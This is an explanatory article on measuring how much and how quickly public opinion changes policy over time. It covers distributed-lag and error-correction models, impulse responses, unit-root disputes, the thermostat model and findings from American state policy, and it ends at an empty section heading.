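# Response lags, time horizons and irreversibility in measuring human influence over outcomes

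## What does it mean to measure influence over a period of time?

Political scientists measure people's influence over their society by asking how much its laws and living conditions would differ if the people had wanted something different. The answer depends on how much time passes between people changing their minds and the measurement. Legislatures take time to act, agencies take time to carry out what legislatures decide, and some outcomes eventually become impossible to change. Work on delayed influence takes its measures of opinion and policy from research on political representation, and its methods for tracing a cause's effects over many years from time-series statistics.

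Suppose a state pays its coal mines a subsidy of $100 million a year, and most voters approve. Opinion then changes permanently, and the typical voter wants the subsidy abolished. A year later, the subsidy is still $100 million. After four years and an election, the legislature has cut it to $70 million, and after thirty years it is zero. An observer who divides the change in the subsidy by the change voters wanted gets 0, 0.3 and 1 at these three times. The same change of opinion therefore seems to have had no influence, a little influence or complete influence, depending on when the observer measures it.

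Even the last reading is probably wrong, because it compares the subsidy with its own past. Mines run out of coal and close regardless of public opinion. Suppose the subsidy would have shrunk to $40 million by year thirty even if opinion had never changed. Then the change in voters' opinion accounts for only the last $40 million of the fall, and their influence at thirty years is 0.4. Influence in this sense is how much outcomes would differ if preferences differed and everything else stayed the same. Researchers can't observe what would have happened if opinion had not changed, so they have to estimate it, and the longer the period, the more other things have had time to change.

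### Responsiveness as a slope

The usual way to put a number on this goes back to the political scientist Christopher Achen. Bartels, Clinton and Geer (2013), in *Representation*, recount the history. In 1963 Warren Miller and Donald Stokes compared the votes of 116 members of Congress with the attitudes of people in their districts, and read a strong correlation as a sign of constituency influence. Achen suggested in the late 1970s that researchers should fit a straight line instead:

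*Y* = *a* + *βX* + *e*

Here *X* measures opinion in a legislator's district, *Y* measures how the legislator votes, *a* is the height of the line where *X* is zero, and *e* is the part of *Y* that opinion does not account for. The slope *β*, which Achen called responsiveness, is how much *Y* rises when *X* rises by one unit. If legislators ignored their constituents, the slope would be zero.

*“Congruence” and “Responsiveness” in the Study of Representation* (Matsusaka, 2025) estimates such a slope from 4,192 votes by American state legislators on 33 laws that opponents later forced to a referendum. The referendums measured each district's support for the exact law its legislator had voted on, which opinion polls rarely do. The slope was 1.08, meaning that when support for a law was one percentage point higher in a district, its legislator was about 1.08 points more likely to have voted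 for it.

A slope like that doesn't prove that people are getting what they want. In Matsusaka's example, the minimum wage is $11 and citizens want $10, but then they change their minds and want $11. A government that raises the wage to $12 has followed them dollar for dollar, yet the wage is still a dollar too high. If the government does nothing, the slope is zero even though the wage is now exactly what citizens want. Researchers use the term congruence for how close policy is to preferences. *Measuring representation* (Louwerse and Andeweg, 2020) treats congruence as static and responsiveness as dynamic.

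Responsiveness and congruence also appear unrelated in real votes. Legislators in Matsusaka's data voted with their district's majority 66 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent that coin-tossing would produce. But when he calculated both measures for each of 66 pairings of a law with a legislative chamber, he found no visible tendency for high responsiveness slopes to go with high congruence. He asks what responsiveness captures if it does not capture alignment. Influence seems a good answer, since alignment can occur without it. The government that stayed at $11 gave people what they wanted by luck, and would have stayed there whatever they wanted.

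Achen's slope is hard to apply to questions about time. Matsusaka's slope of 1.08 compares districts with each other, each at one moment, so it doesn't measure how long a response takes. A district that has been conservative for fifty years has had fifty years to pick legislators to its taste, so a slope across districts probably mixes last year's influence with influence that is decades old, without showing how much of each it contains. It may also include some influence of legislators on voters. Matsusaka concedes that a legislator's vote could have swayed opinion before the referendum, though he thinks this unlikely because few citizens know how their representative voted on such bills. To learn how influence unfolds, a researcher has to track what happens after preferences change.

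The researcher also has to decide whose preferences to track. Bashir (2015), in a critique of a 2014 article by Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, quotes the article's main finding that economic elites and business groups have substantial independent effects on American policy, while average citizens have little or none. A group's independent effect is the slope that remains when the statistician holds the other groups' preferences fixed. Gilens and Page's estimates are disputed, but the slope for "the public" can be steep or shallow depending on who counts as the public.

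### Horizons, and shifts that last or don't

The response horizon is the time between a change in preferences and the measurement of the outcome. In the coal case, the observer used horizons of one, four and thirty years.

Whether the change of mind lasts also matters. A temporary shift is a preference change that lasts one period (usually a year) and then disappears, as when a mining accident turns people against coal for a while. A permanent shift stays. Suppose that a temporary shift of one unit leaves the outcome 0.2 higher than it would otherwise have been after one year, 0.3 higher after two years, 0.1 higher after three, and no higher from the fourth year on. Statisticians call this spreading of one cause's effect over several later periods a distributed lag.

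A permanent shift is the same as a fresh temporary shift every year. So if the effects simply add up, the outcome stands 0.2 higher after one year, 0.5 higher after two (0.2 + 0.3), and 0.6 higher after three, where it stays. The 0.2 is the immediate responsiveness: the change in the outcome within the first period after preferences change by one unit. The 0.6 is the eventual responsiveness: the change after all the delayed effects of a permanent one-unit shift have arrived. (In a stable linear model it equals what econometricians call the long-run multiplier, which has a short formula of its own.)

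The effects of public opinion on policy may not simply add up over time. *Effects of Public Opinion on Policy* (Page and Shapiro 2014, first printed in 1983) compared American opinion and policy from 1935 to 1979 and found considerable agreement between changes in the two, especially when the change in opinion was large and stable and the issue was salient. Legislators have good reason to wait out a shift in opinion that they suspect will pass. If they do, a lasting shift would move policy by more than the summed effects of separate one-year shifts. Large, lasting changes may also just be easier to detect in survey data. Either way, an estimate based on small, short-lived changes in opinion may be a poor guide to the effect of a lasting one.

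### Slow, weak and absent influence

Plotting the change in the outcome against the response horizon gives the response curve. Here are three, each following a permanent shift of one unit, with invented figures:

| Influence | 1 year | 4 years | 10 years | 30 years | 60 years | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.71 | 0.86 | ▁▂▄▇█ |
| Weak | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | ▁▁▁▁▁ |
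| Absent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | ····· |

After one year the slow curve and the weak one are indistinguishable. By year four the slow curve is nearly twice as high, but the gap is only 0.08, which is easy to miss because opinion surveys and policy scores are noisy. By year thirty the slow curve is seven times as high. Low immediate responsiveness is therefore very weak evidence about eventual responsiveness, and two societies with identical first-year figures may differ greatly in how far their members can steer them.

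Something like the slow curve appears in real data. *Policy Preferences and Policy Change* (Caughey and Warshaw 2018) used eight decades of records from the American states and found that the liberalism of a state's public predicts later changes in the liberalism of its policies, with small yearly changes adding up to large ones. An observer with only a year or two of that record would have seen little change.

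No finite period of observation can establish that influence is absent. A response curve can stay flat for twenty years and then jump, for example when a court has blocked every attempt at reform and the last judge who opposed it retires. To conclude that influence is absent rather than not yet visible, an observer needs independent reason to think that people's preferences can no longer affect the outcome by any means.

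### Where the years go

A delay is easier to reason about in stages. Legislators first have to notice that opinion has changed. Then they have to decide, which means finding a majority and room on the agenda. An agency then has to implement the decision, and the decision has to affect what people originally cared about.

Suppose that in the coal state, noticing takes one year and deciding takes three. The agency honours existing contracts for two more years, and another ten pass before enough mines have closed for the air to be noticeably cleaner. Someone who watches the budget records a lag of four years, while someone who watches the air records sixteen. Both are correct, but the first has measured how long it takes to pass a law and the second how long it takes to change a condition. If they publish their figures under the same heading, readers will think the figures conflict.

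Even within lawmaking, measured influence depends on when measurement stops. Every law in Matsusaka's sample had passed the legislature and been signed by the governor. Voters then repealed fifteen of the thirty-three by referendum, usually some months later. A study that stopped measuring at the signature would have counted fifteen policy changes that did not last.

A stage can shrink a response as well as delay it. The legislature may cut the subsidy by less than voters wanted, the agency may grant exemptions, and the remaining mines may expand. So the curve for a condition will often be lower than the curve for the law behind it, as well as starting later. Most of the evidence comes from the early stages. Matsusaka, like Bartels and colleagues, looks at how legislators vote, and Caughey and Warshaw look at state policy. These are reasonable measures, and much easier to obtain than measures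 of clean air, but a lag estimated from votes or statutes is best read as a lower bound on the wait for anything that people experience.

### When the calendar matters

So far there has been a single clock, counting the years since preferences changed. A fuller description needs two dates. Write *K*(*t*, *s*) for the effect on the outcome at date *t* of a temporary one-unit preference change at date *s*. If effects add up, the outcome at any date is

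*Y*(*t*) = *B*(*t*) + the sum, over all earlier dates *s*, of *K*(*t*, *s*) × *x*(*s*)

where *B*(*t*) is what the outcome would have been had preferences never moved, and *x*(*s*) is the size of the preference change at date *s*.

Most studies assume that *K* depends only on the gap between the two dates, *t* minus *s*, so a change of mind in 1950 has as much effect by 1954 as one in 2000 has by 2004. They assume this for practical reasons, because history runs only once and a researcher who let every pair of dates have its own *K* would have far more unknowns than observations.

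Strictly speaking, the assumption is false. Caughey and Warshaw report that the states have grown more responsive over time. Bartels and colleagues, who studied the House of Representatives from 1875 to 2010, found that responsiveness in the one-party South was low and gradually fell through the early twentieth century, while outside the South it rose and fell. Researchers can handle such drift by estimating a separate curve for each era, as long as each era has enough data.

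Lock-in is harder to handle. An outcome is locked in when it no longer responds to changes in preferences. In the earlier example, a temporary shift had effects of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1. Suppose now that the outcome locks in at the end of 2002.

- A temporary shift in 2000 would have left no trace by 2004. Now the outcome freezes with the shift's second-year effect still in it, and the 0.3 stays for good.
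- A permanent shift that began in 2000 gets stuck at 0.5 and never reaches 0.6.
- A permanent shift that begins in 2002 achieves nothing, since its first effect would have arrived in 2003.

*K*(2002, 2000) is 0.3 and *K*(2004, 2002) is 0, although the gap is two years in both. A passing mood at the right moment therefore has more effect than a settled conviction formed two years later. A researcher who had estimated the response curve from data up to 2002 would have got every number right and still been wrong about the effect of every later change of mind, because those data need not have contained any sign of the coming lock.

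*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that gradually replacing people with AI systems in the economy, culture and government could end in an "effectively irreversible loss of human influence". If this is right, response curves from the past century could greatly overstate what later generations will be able to change, however long they wait.

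## How is a delayed response estimated from data?

A researcher usually starts with *X*(*t*), a measure of what the public wanted in year *t*, and *Y*(*t*), a measure of policy in the same year. A record of sixty or eighty years is too short to estimate a separate coefficient precisely for every lag going back thirty years, especially because opinion in one year closely resembles opinion the year before. Researchers therefore use last year's policy as a substitute for most of the opinion history.

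### One equation for a whole curve

The usual equation is the autoregressive distributed lag model:

*Y*(*t*) = *a* + *αY*(*t*−1) + *β*₀*X*(*t*) + *β*₁*X*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*)

The term *αY*(*t*−1) is the part of last year's policy that carries over into this year. Persistence, *α*, is often high because programmes have budgets, staff and beneficiaries. The immediate responsiveness, *β*₀, is the effect of this year's opinion on this year's policy. *β*₁ is the additional effect of last year's opinion, beyond its effect on last year's policy. The constant *a* sets the level of policy when *X* is zero, and *e*(*t*) is everything else that moved policy that year.

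*Taking Time Seriously* (De Boef and Keele 2008), the article that brought much of this toolkit into political science, uses a simulated example with *α* = 0.75, *β*₀ = 0.50 and *β*₁ = 0.25. If each period is a year and *X* rises by one unit for a single year, policy rises by 0.50 in that year. The next year, three quarters of that increase remains (0.375) and the lagged effect of *X* adds 0.25, so policy is 0.625 higher than it otherwise would be, a larger effect than in the first year. After that, *X* adds nothing more, and each year's effect is three quarters of the previous year's: 0.469, 0.352, 0.264 and so on.

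For a permanent shift, the yearly effects add up. Policy stands 0.50 higher in the first year, then 1.125, 1.594, 1.945 and 2.209, and by the tenth year it has reached 2.81. To find where it stops, suppose that opinion has settled at *x* and policy has settled at *y*. Then this year's policy equals last year's, and the equation becomes

*y* = *a* + *αy* + (*β*₀ + *β*₁)*x*

Solving for *y* gives

*y* = *a*/(1 − *α*) + [(*β*₀ + *β*₁)/(1 − *α*)]*x*

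The fraction in square brackets is the long-run multiplier, here 0.75/0.25 = 3, which is six times the immediate responsiveness. Researchers often leave this calculation out. De Boef and Keele reviewed articles in three leading political science journals from 1995 to 2005 and found that, among the 65 that used time-series regressions other than error correction models, only 26 percent interpreted any dynamic quantity.

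### Median and mean lag

The median lag is the first lag by which at least half of the eventual response has arrived. In the example, 2.5 of the 3 units are still to come after the first year, and a quarter of the remainder arrives each year after that. So the amount outstanding after lag *r* is 2.5 × 0.75^*r*. That is 1.875 at lag 1 and 1.406 at lag 2, where it first drops below half of 3, so the median lag is 2. (Lags count from zero, so lag 2 is the third year. It's easy to be a year out when comparing figures from different authors.)

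The mean lag is the average wait for a unit of effect, weighting each lag by its share of the total:

(0 × 0.50 + 1 × 0.625 + 2 × 0.469 + …)/3

There is a shorter way to get it. Of the total push of 0.75, one third enters through *β*₁ and so starts a year late, which adds a third of a year to the average. Every push then fades by a quarter a year, and the average wait for something that fades geometrically is *α*/(1 − *α*), or three years here. So

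mean lag = *β*₁/(*β*₀ + *β*₁) + *α*/(1 − *α*) = 1/3 + 3 ≈ 3.3

The mean is longer than the median because a small part of the effect takes a very long time. Neither figure makes much sense when some yearly effects are positive and others negative, as happens when policy overshoots and then falls back. In that case, plotting the curve is better.

De Boef and Keele write that, in their experience, political processes tend to have mean lags of about six quarters or less. However, their examples rely heavily on approval ratings, which can change without any action by a legislature.

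### The same equation as a gap that closes

Many articles use what looks like a different method, the error correction model. To get it, subtract *Y*(*t*−1) from both sides of the original equation, then add and subtract *β*₀*X*(*t*−1) on the right. Writing Δ for the change since last year, the result is

Δ*Y*(*t*) = *a* + (*α* − 1)*Y*(*t*−1) + *β*₀Δ*X*(*t*) + (*β*₀ + *β*₁)*X*(*t*−1) + *e*(*t*)

With the example's numbers, and *a* set to zero, this becomes

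Δ*Y*(*t*) = 0.50Δ*X*(*t*) − 0.25[*Y*(*t*−1) − 3*X*(*t*−1)] + *e*(*t*)

The term in square brackets is the distance between last year's policy and the level that last year's opinion would eventually produce. Each year policy closes a quarter of that distance. After a permanent shift in opinion, policy first rises by 0.50, which leaves it 2.5 short of 3, then by 0.625, 0.469, 0.352 and so on. These numbers match the earlier ones because the equation is the same.

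The two versions can look very different in a results table. When De Boef and Keele fitted both to the same simulated data, the original form explained 94 percent of the variation in its dependent variable and the rearranged form 45 percent, only because levels are easier to predict than changes. Their estimates of the multiplier were 3.12 and 3.08, which differ only because of rounding. A third version, which estimates the multiplier directly, gave 3.06 with a standard error of 0.18. That implies a margin of about 0.35 either way, even with 249 observations, and very few annual series on public opinion are that long.

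### What simpler models force on the curve

Researchers often drop terms from the equation. Each omission fixes part of the response curve before anyone has looked at the data. The table gives the yearly effects of a temporary shift that a researcher would find by fitting simplified models to an endless series from the example. (As in De Boef and Keele's simulation, *X* has a persistence of 0.75 of its own. The Koyck row also needs the noise in *X* and *Y* to be equally large.)

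| Model | Terms dropped | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | none | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 3.00 |
| Static | *Y*(*t*−1), *X*(*t*−1) | 1.57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.57 |
| Finite lag | *Y*(*t*−1) | 0.50 | 1.43 | 0 | 0 | 1.93 |
| Koyck | *X*(*t*−1) | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 3.06 |
| Dead start | *X*(*t*) | 0 | 0.63 | 0.47 | 0.35 | 2.50 |

The static model assumes the whole response occurs in the first year. Its estimate of 1.57 is three times the true immediate effect and about half the eventual one, so it measures neither. The finite-lag model allows no effects after the second year, so it attributes later ones to that year. The Koyck model requires the effect to be largest at first and then shrink by a constant fraction each year, so it can't represent a response that builds up. Its total is nearly right here only by luck, and with other coefficients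 it can be far off. The dead-start model assumes no response in the first year. That may be reasonable when a legislature sets its budget a year ahead, but then the researcher should be able to confirm it by fitting the full model and finding a *β*₀ near zero.

Such checks were rare. Of the 73 articles De Boef and Keele surveyed, ten started with a general model or tested the terms they had dropped. Skipping these checks can change the results substantially. Duane Swank and Sven Steinmo had studied labour taxes in rich democracies from 1981 to 1995 using a mixture of Koyck and dead-start terms. De Boef and Keele calculated that this model implied an eventual cut of 88 points in the tax rate for each unit of liberalisation of capital controls. In the general model, the cut was about 4 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero. Only one of the four variables that had originally seemed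 to matter still did, while four others now did too.

### Following a shock forward

The equation above only lets opinion influence policy. If policy also changes opinion, one equation isn't enough. A vector autoregression gives each variable its own equation, with past values of all the variables on the right-hand side. The researcher adds a one-off surprise to opinion, calculates next year's opinion and policy, feeds those back in, and repeats for as many years as needed. The resulting path is called an impulse response.

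An impulse response measures the effect of a surprise that fades at its usual rate, though it is easily mistaken for the effect of a temporary or a permanent shift. Surprises in opinion usually fade gradually. In De Boef and Keele's example, three quarters of a one-unit surprise remains after one year and nine sixteenths after two. Policy's response to this fading surprise is 0.50, 1.00, 1.22, 1.27, 1.21 and 1.11 over six years. The fourth-year effect is 0.35 if the change in opinion lasts one year, 1.27 if it fades at the usual rate, and 1.95 if it is permanent. Dividing the sum of the policy response over all years (12) by the sum of the opinion response (4) gives the eventual responsiveness, which is again 3.

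The economist Òscar Jordà (2005), in *Estimation and Inference of Impulse Responses by Local Projections*, proposed a more direct route. For each horizon *h*, the researcher runs a separate regression of policy *h* years later on opinion now:

*Y*(*t*+*h*) = *a*ₕ + *θ*ₕ*X*(*t*) + controls + *e*(*t*+*h*)

The controls include last year's opinion and policy. The slope *θ*₄ is the response after four years, and *θ*₁₀ is the response after ten. Plotting the slopes in order gives the curve, though *θ*₁₀ need not follow smoothly from *θ*₉.

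Economists argued for years over whether to trust local projections or vector autoregressions. *Local Projections and VARs Estimate the Same Impulse Responses* (Plagborg-Møller and Wolf, 2021) proved that the two methods give the same curve with unlimited data and unlimited lags. With real data, their estimates differ at long horizons. Suppose that a change in opinion has a second wave of effects twenty years later, when judges appointed as a result reach the highest court. A vector autoregression with two lags has no term for this delayed effect. It extrapolates from how policy moves over one or two years, so it estimates a smooth decline through year twenty and beyond, with a misleadingly narrow margin of error. A local projection at *h* = 20 could detect the second wave, but from so few observations that the estimate might be mostly noise.

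Montiel Olea, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2025), in the primer *Local Projections or VARs?*, describe the choice between the two methods as a trade-off between bias and variance. A vector autoregression with few lags has low variance but possibly serious bias, while local projections have low bias but high variance. They advise accepting the higher variance, because otherwise the stated margins of error can't be trusted. They recommend vector autoregressions only with many lags, which make the two methods nearly equivalent. This advice seems right for horizons of decades, although the resulting intervals will often be too wide to support a conclusion.

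Neither method alone can establish that opinion caused the change in policy. For example, a recession may turn voters toward welfare spending and also raise that spending automatically. Keele, Linn and Webb (2016) write in *Treating Time with All Due Seriousness* that a causal reading requires *X*, the presumed cause, to move as if at random, and they question whether this holds in many cases. A referendum decided by a handful of votes, or a scandal unrelated to the policy, comes closer to random movement than ordinary drift in the polls does.

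### When persistence is close to one

The multiplier has 1 − *α* as its denominator, so it grows without limit as *α* approaches 1. Here is the example again, with the same *β*₀ and *β*₁ but three values of persistence, after a permanent one-unit shift:

| *α* | First year | Fourth year | Tenth year | Eventually | Mean lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.50 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 3 | 3.3 years |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 2.2 | 4.0 | 5 | 6.0 years |
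| 0.95 | 0.50 | 2.6 | 5.9 | 15 | 19.3 years |

Suppose a researcher estimates *α* at 0.85, give or take 0.10. The estimated eventual responsiveness is then 5, with a range of 3 to 15, and the usual symmetrical margin of error would hide how lopsided that range is. The fourth-year response is much better determined, between 1.9 and 2.6. Much of the trouble comes from estimating the response over an unlimited horizon, so a researcher gets a more dependable answer by choosing a horizon within the period the data cover.

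At *α* = 1 the series has a unit root, which means that shocks never fade and the series wanders. A series whose shocks do fade is called stationary. Two unrelated wandering series will often drift the same way for decades, and an ordinary regression will then show a strong relationship between them. Udny Yule described this problem in 1926, and Webb (2024), in *Beyond the Unit Root Question*, notes that it is worse in longer series. It is a real risk in studies of opinion and policy, which both drift slowly. In short series, tests for a unit root can hardly distinguish an *α* of 0.95 from 1.

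This hazard led to a long dispute. Grant and Lebo (2016), in *Error Correction Methods with Political Time Series*, objected that political scientists treated the error correction model as suitable for almost anything. They argued that stationary and wandering series can't go in the same equation, and that researchers who combined them were finding relationships that weren't there. They preferred fractional integration, in which shocks fade, but much more slowly than at a constant percentage rate. After thirty years, about 0.02 percent of a shock is left if it fades at a constant rate with a yearly persistence of 0.75, compared with about 6 percent in a fractional model with a memory parameter of 0.4 (where 0 means no long memory and 1 means a unit root).

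Keele and colleagues replied that the error correction model can't be worse than the distributed lag model, because the two are algebraically identical. To see how badly both could perform, they generated 1,000 pairs of unrelated series for each setting and counted how often the multiplier was statistically significant. With a sound test, this should happen for about 5 percent of pairs.

| Persistence of both series | 100 periods | 250 periods |
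|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 4.7% | 4.6% |
| 0.90 | 9.5% | 6.6% |
| 0.99 | 15.4% | 12.0% |

So Grant and Lebo's worry has some merit, though it applies to every regression of this kind, mostly when the series is short and highly persistent. Keele and colleagues showed that the fractional method proposed as a remedy has a similar weakness. When they simulated series of 250 observations with short-run persistence but no long memory, the method detected long memory more than a third of the time. They also concede that many of the disputed samples are so small that researchers should hesitate to make bold claims from any time-series model.

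Others thought that Grant and Lebo had condemned too much. Enns, Kelly and colleagues (2016) re-examined two of the articles they had criticized and judged their methods and findings sound. Enns and Wlezien (2017), in *Understanding Equation Balance in Time Series Regression*, simulated unrelated pairs in which one series wandered and the other was stationary. With the full distributed lag model, false positives stayed near 5 percent, even with only 50 periods. But they counted false positives for the separate coefficients on *X*, and a multiplier also depends on *α*, so the result is less reassuring about eventual responsiveness. In their applied case, an earlier study had found that politics and policy affect the income share of America's richest 1 percent. Grant and Lebo's fractional methods made every political and policy effect disappear, and Enns and Wlezien think this is because the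 methods filtered out real relationships.

Members of the two camps then worked together on *A Bounds Approach to Inference Using the Long Run Multiplier* (Webb, Linn and Lebo, 2019), which starts from the premise that nobody can reliably tell which kind of series they have. The researcher divides the estimated multiplier by its standard error, as in any *t*-test, but compares the result with two thresholds instead of one. Webb and colleagues found the thresholds by simulating unrelated series with every combination of stationary and wandering variables. For one explanatory variable and 150 periods, the thresholds are about 1.0 and 3.7. Above 3.7, the researcher can conclude that there is a long-run relationship, whatever the kind of series. Below 1.0, the researcher can't claim one. In between, the test is inconclusive because the answer depends on properties of the series that the researcher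 doesn't know. The conventional threshold of 1.96 is within this inconclusive range, so many published long-run effects probably are too.

The bounds test addresses whether there is a long-run effect but doesn't estimate its size. Nieman and Peterson (2026), in *Long-run confidence*, suggest a Bayesian method for doing that. They start by treating all values of *α* within its theoretical limits as equally likely, use the data to narrow them down, and then draw thousands of plausible sets of coefficients. Calculating the multiplier for each draw gives its whole distribution, including any lopsidedness. They report that this gives more accurate margins of error in short series than the standard approximations do. But if a short record leaves *α* = 0.98 plausible, the distribution will include some very large multipliers that a better method of calculation won't remove.

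### Too few long windows

Eighty years of annual data contain fifty pairs of years that are thirty years apart, but the windows they span overlap heavily. The window starting in 1940, for example, shares twenty-nine of its thirty years with the one starting in 1941. Only two windows fit into the record without overlapping. An estimate of the thirty-year response from one country's history is therefore based on something closer to two independent observations than to fifty, and a regression that ignores the overlap will make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

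The usual remedy is to study many places at once, as Caughey and Warshaw did with the American states. But fifty states provide less information than fifty independent histories would, because they went through the same Depression and wars and are subject to the same Supreme Court. Pooling also gives every state the same *α*, so if the true values differ, the estimate may not describe any state.

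Short records also increase the risk of overfitting. Keele and colleagues warn that a model with many coefficients and few years of data will fit the noise in those years. Using fewer coefficients makes the estimates steadier, but it again forces the response into shapes like those of the static and Koyck models. A researcher with one short series can't avoid this trade-off, but can estimate the curve up to a horizon that the data cover several times over and label anything beyond it as extrapolation.

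### When policy changes what people want

So far a permanent shift in preferences has meant that *X* rises and stays up. Christopher Wlezien (1995), in *The Public as Thermostat*, explained why survey answers often won't behave like this. Polls rarely ask how much the government should spend on schools. They ask whether it should spend more, less or about the same. The answers measure a gap:

*R*(*t*) = *P*\*(*t*) − *P*(*t*)

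Here *P*\* is the level of policy people want, *P* is the level they have, and *R* is their relative preference. *R* falls when spending rises, much as a thermostat turns off the heat once the room is warm.

Suppose that spending is 100, that the public comes to want 110 permanently, and that the government closes a fifth of the gap each year. Spending rises to 102, then 103.6, then 104.9. Polls show that the public wants 10 more at first, then 8, then 6.4, then 5.1. A researcher looking only at the polls would conclude that the public's enthusiasm was temporary, when the demand for more fell because spending was rising toward the level the public still wanted.

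The measured influence depends heavily on which of these quantities goes into the equation as *X*. In terms of the level that people want, the example is

*P*(*t*) = 0.8*P*(*t*−1) + 0.2*P*\*(*t*−1)

so persistence is 0.8 and the multiplier is 0.2/0.2 = 1: people eventually get exactly what they want. In terms of the polled gap it is

*P*(*t*) = *P*(*t*−1) + 0.2*R*(*t*−1)

and now *α* is 1 and there is no finite multiplier at all. The algebra is fine. A permanent one-unit shift in *R* would mean a public that always wants one unit more than it has, however much it gets, and a government that kept responding to such a public would raise spending for ever. But nobody measuring influence has that public in mind. So researchers should define the preference change as a change in the level people want. Where polls record only the gap, they can add the level of policy back in, or estimate two equations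 together, one for how policy follows opinion and one for how opinion reacts to policy.

In *Degrees of Democracy*, Soroka and Wlezien (2010) used two equations to estimate how public preferences respond to government spending and how spending responds to those preferences in the United States, Britain and Canada. They found both responses, but their strength varied by country and policy area.

The evidence for the thermostat is less secure over long horizons. Webb and colleagues applied their bounds test to an index of how much government Americans wanted, covering 168 quarters from 1968 to 2010. A lasting one-point rise in an index of liberal policy lowered the public's appetite for more by an estimated 0.45 points, as a thermostat would. The *t*-statistic of −2.23 passes the conventional test, but in their framework, with three explanatory variables, its absolute value falls between thresholds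 of roughly 1.0 and 3.6, so the result is inconclusive. Their equation also assumes that opinion does not affect policy, which is the effect researchers studying public influence want to measure. They concede that their preliminary tests of this assumption were ambiguous.

### Coefficients that change

The multiplier can change a great deal when responsiveness shifts from one era to the next. If *α* rose from 0.5 before a constitutional reform to 0.9 after it, while *β*₀ and *β*₁ kept their values from the example, the multiplier would rise from 1.5 to 7.5. Researchers can test for such breaks, but fitting each era separately divides an already short series.

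A break in the level of policy distorts the estimates even when the coefficients are constant. Suppose that spending hovers around 10 for forty years, a court ruling doubles it overnight, and it hovers around 20 for the next forty. Last year's spending then predicts this year's almost perfectly in every year but one. A regression that leaves out the ruling will put *α* close to 1 however quickly ordinary shocks fade, which makes the multiplier huge. Keele and colleagues note that an overlooked break can also make a stationary series appear nonstationary in pre-tests. The remedy is to find out what happened in the years when the series jumped and give the event its own term in the equation.

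Researchers have no comparable remedy for a change after the sample ends, such as a lock-in, which would set *α* to 1 and both *β*s to 0. They have to judge the chance of such a change from other evidence.

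## How long does policy take to follow public opinion?

Estimates range from under a year to about half a century. Much of the spread comes from differences in what researchers measured and how long they tracked it. The best long record comes from the American states, where researchers can compare each state's laws with public opinion there as far back as the 1930s.

### Eighty years of American states

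The 2018 article by Caughey and Warshaw covers nearly 150 state policies from 1936 to 2014. For public opinion, they used about 1.5 million survey answers on more than 300 issues, according to MIT News' *People power*. They reduced these data to two scores for each state and year, one for how liberal its policies were and one for how liberal its public was. The method resembles exam marking, in that a policy only the most liberal states have adopted works like a hard question, and a state that has it earns a higher score.

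Economic and social issues get separate opinion scores. In the Niskanen Center interview *Are Red and Blue States Making Red and Blue Policies?* (2018), Warshaw explained that in the mid-twentieth century many of the states most liberal on economic issues were Southern states that were very conservative on social and racial issues. A single score would have misleadingly placed them in the middle.

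The core of the design is a dynamic panel model, which follows many states over many years and includes past policy in the equation:

policy this year = *α* × policy last year + *β* × opinion last year + other terms

Vermont's laws differ from Mississippi's for many reasons that predate opinion surveys. The equation starts from last year's policy, so it tests only whether a state's laws move to the left from there when its public is liberal.

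Both scores are estimates. Random error in the opinion score usually makes *β* look too small. Random error in the policy score makes *α* look too small, because one year's error is unrelated to the next year's. If true persistence is 0.935 and a third of the variation in the policy score is noise, a regression of the score on its own previous value would give a persistence of only 0.62. A response that takes ten years to get halfway would then seem to get there in the second year. Caughey and Warshaw therefore adjust their estimates for measurement error.

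For social policy outside the South, they found a first-year effect of 0.036, a persistence of 0.935 and a long-run multiplier of 0.57, with a standard error of 0.17. All of these are in standard deviations. So if a state's public became one standard deviation more liberal and stayed that way, its policies would be 0.036 standard deviations more liberal after a year, and eventually a little over half a standard deviation more liberal. The response after *h* years is

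*β*(1 − *α*^*h*)/(1 − *α*)

which gives about 0.04 after one year, 0.13 after four, 0.27 after ten, 0.41 after twenty and 0.53 after fifty. (With these rounded coefficients the curve ends at 0.55 rather than 0.57.) Half of the effect takes a little over ten years to arrive, and 95 percent of it takes about forty-five. Someone who stops watching after four years sees less than a quarter.

The later part of this curve is much less certain than the early part. The standard error alone gives a range of about 0.24 to 0.90 for the eventual response. Because the equation includes only one lag of policy, it assumes that the gap between the current and eventual response shrinks by the same proportion each year, so the figure for year fifty is mostly extrapolated from changes between one year and the next.

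The curve above is also smooth because it averages over many laws. *Dynamic Democracy* (Caughey and Warshaw 2022) describes how Vermont's laws on gay rights changed in jumps. The state decriminalised sodomy in 1977, strengthened employment protections in 1991–92, and legalised civil unions in 2000 and same-sex marriage in 2009. If every law that will eventually follow opinion has a 6.5 percent chance of doing so in any given year, the average over many such laws has exactly the shape of the curve, even though no single law changes gradually. Half of these laws would change within about ten years, and one in twenty would take longer than forty-four. For any one law, the curve is therefore closer to the odds that it will have changed by a given year than to a timetable.

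### Weaker responses on economics and in the South

The response was weaker for economic policy. Warshaw told the Niskanen Center that this may be because competition between states limits what a legislature can do about taxes and wages, or because people hold more coherent views on social issues.

Southern states have also responded less than others since the 1970s, especially on economic issues. Before that, according to MIT News, the two regions were equally responsive. The 2022 book, with data to 2020, puts the first-year effect of opinion on economic policy at 0.08 outside the South and about 0.01 within it. On social issues, which the book calls cultural, the figures are 0.10 and 0.07. Only eleven states count as Southern under this definition, and neither regional difference is statistically distinguishable from zero.

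The response of economic policy to public opinion has also changed over time. The book's estimate of the first-year effect is about zero before 1965, 0.03 from 1965 to 1992, and 0.12 since 1993. Caughey and Warshaw warn that part of this rise may come from the measures. Opinions and policies now line up along a single left–right dimension more than they used to, so the scores capture both more fully.

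### A faster answer from the same authors

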